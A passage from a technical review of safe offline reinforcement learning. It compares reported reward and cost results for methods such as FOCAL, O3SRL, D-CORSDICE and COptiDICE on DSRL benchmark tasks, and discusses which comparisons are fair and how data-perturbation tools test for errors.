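The fairest comparisons are between methods that the same team ran and tuned on the same tasks, such as CORSDICE and COptiDICE in the 38-task test. Across papers, the most comparable results are those on the Bullet suite at a limit of 5, which all use the same eight tasks and three seeds. The next table includes LSPC (from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*), which fits a variational autoencoder by weighted cloning.

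| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE, in the FOCAL test | 0.55 | 7.64 | 7 |
| COptiDICE, in the O3SRL test | 0.55 | 8.80 | 7 |
| FISOR, in the FOCAL test | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0 |
| FISOR, in the O3SRL test | 0.37 | 0.54 | 2 |
| LSPC, in the FOCAL test | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1 |
| D-CORSDICE | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0 |
| O3SRL | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0 |
| FOCAL | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0 |

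The order of the last three is uncertain. FOCAL leads O3SRL, but O3SRL is very slightly ahead if DroneRun is excluded. D-CORSDICE trails both here, but its reward in MetaDrive is higher than FOCAL's (0.43 versus 0.35). In Safety-Gymnasium, the published averages for D-CORSDICE and FOCAL cover different tasks. On the seven tasks they share, D-CORSDICE averages 0.33 and FOCAL averages 0.39, and most of that gap comes from CarGoal1.

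CORSDICE does not belong in this table because it was allowed a total cost of 10, 20 or 40 per run, while FOCAL was allowed 5. Their Bullet rewards are therefore not comparable, although both are 0.54. For the same reason, comparing the scores of CORSDICE and D-CORSDICE does not show how much the diffusion policy helps.

The FOCAL paper and Kim and colleagues' table give CDT identical scores, to two decimal places, on all 24 tasks they share. These scores almost certainly come from one set of experiments and so don't independently confirm each other.

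### Benchmark scores and unseen actions

A method can have a high cost in DSRL without overrating unseen actions. Plain imitation, which estimates no action values, exceeded the cost limit, as it did in the OASIS tests. In the FOCAL test, imitating all the data led to an average cost of 10.58 on the Bullet tasks, higher than COptiDICE's 7.64.

The ranking also shows that avoiding unseen actions during training is not enough to control cost. COptiDICE trains its multipliers only on recorded actions, yet its average cost was many times the limit on tasks where FOCAL and O3SRL stayed under it. FOCAL evaluates its networks at the actions its policy generates. So does the algorithm inside O3SRL, TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to an ordinary actor-critic method. Both methods' imitation terms may have kept the errors small, so these results do not show that evaluating unseen actions is harmless.

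DSRL includes tools for altering the data, which come closer to testing for particular errors. One reduces the number of runs, and Liu and colleagues found that most methods had higher costs with less data. Another relabels some high-cost runs as having low cost and high reward, much like the misleading records of action three in the one-state example. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose when the data contained more of these false records. A third removes runs within a chosen range of reward and cost. All three tools work on whole runs, so none can remove one action from one state while leaving the rest of the data unchanged.
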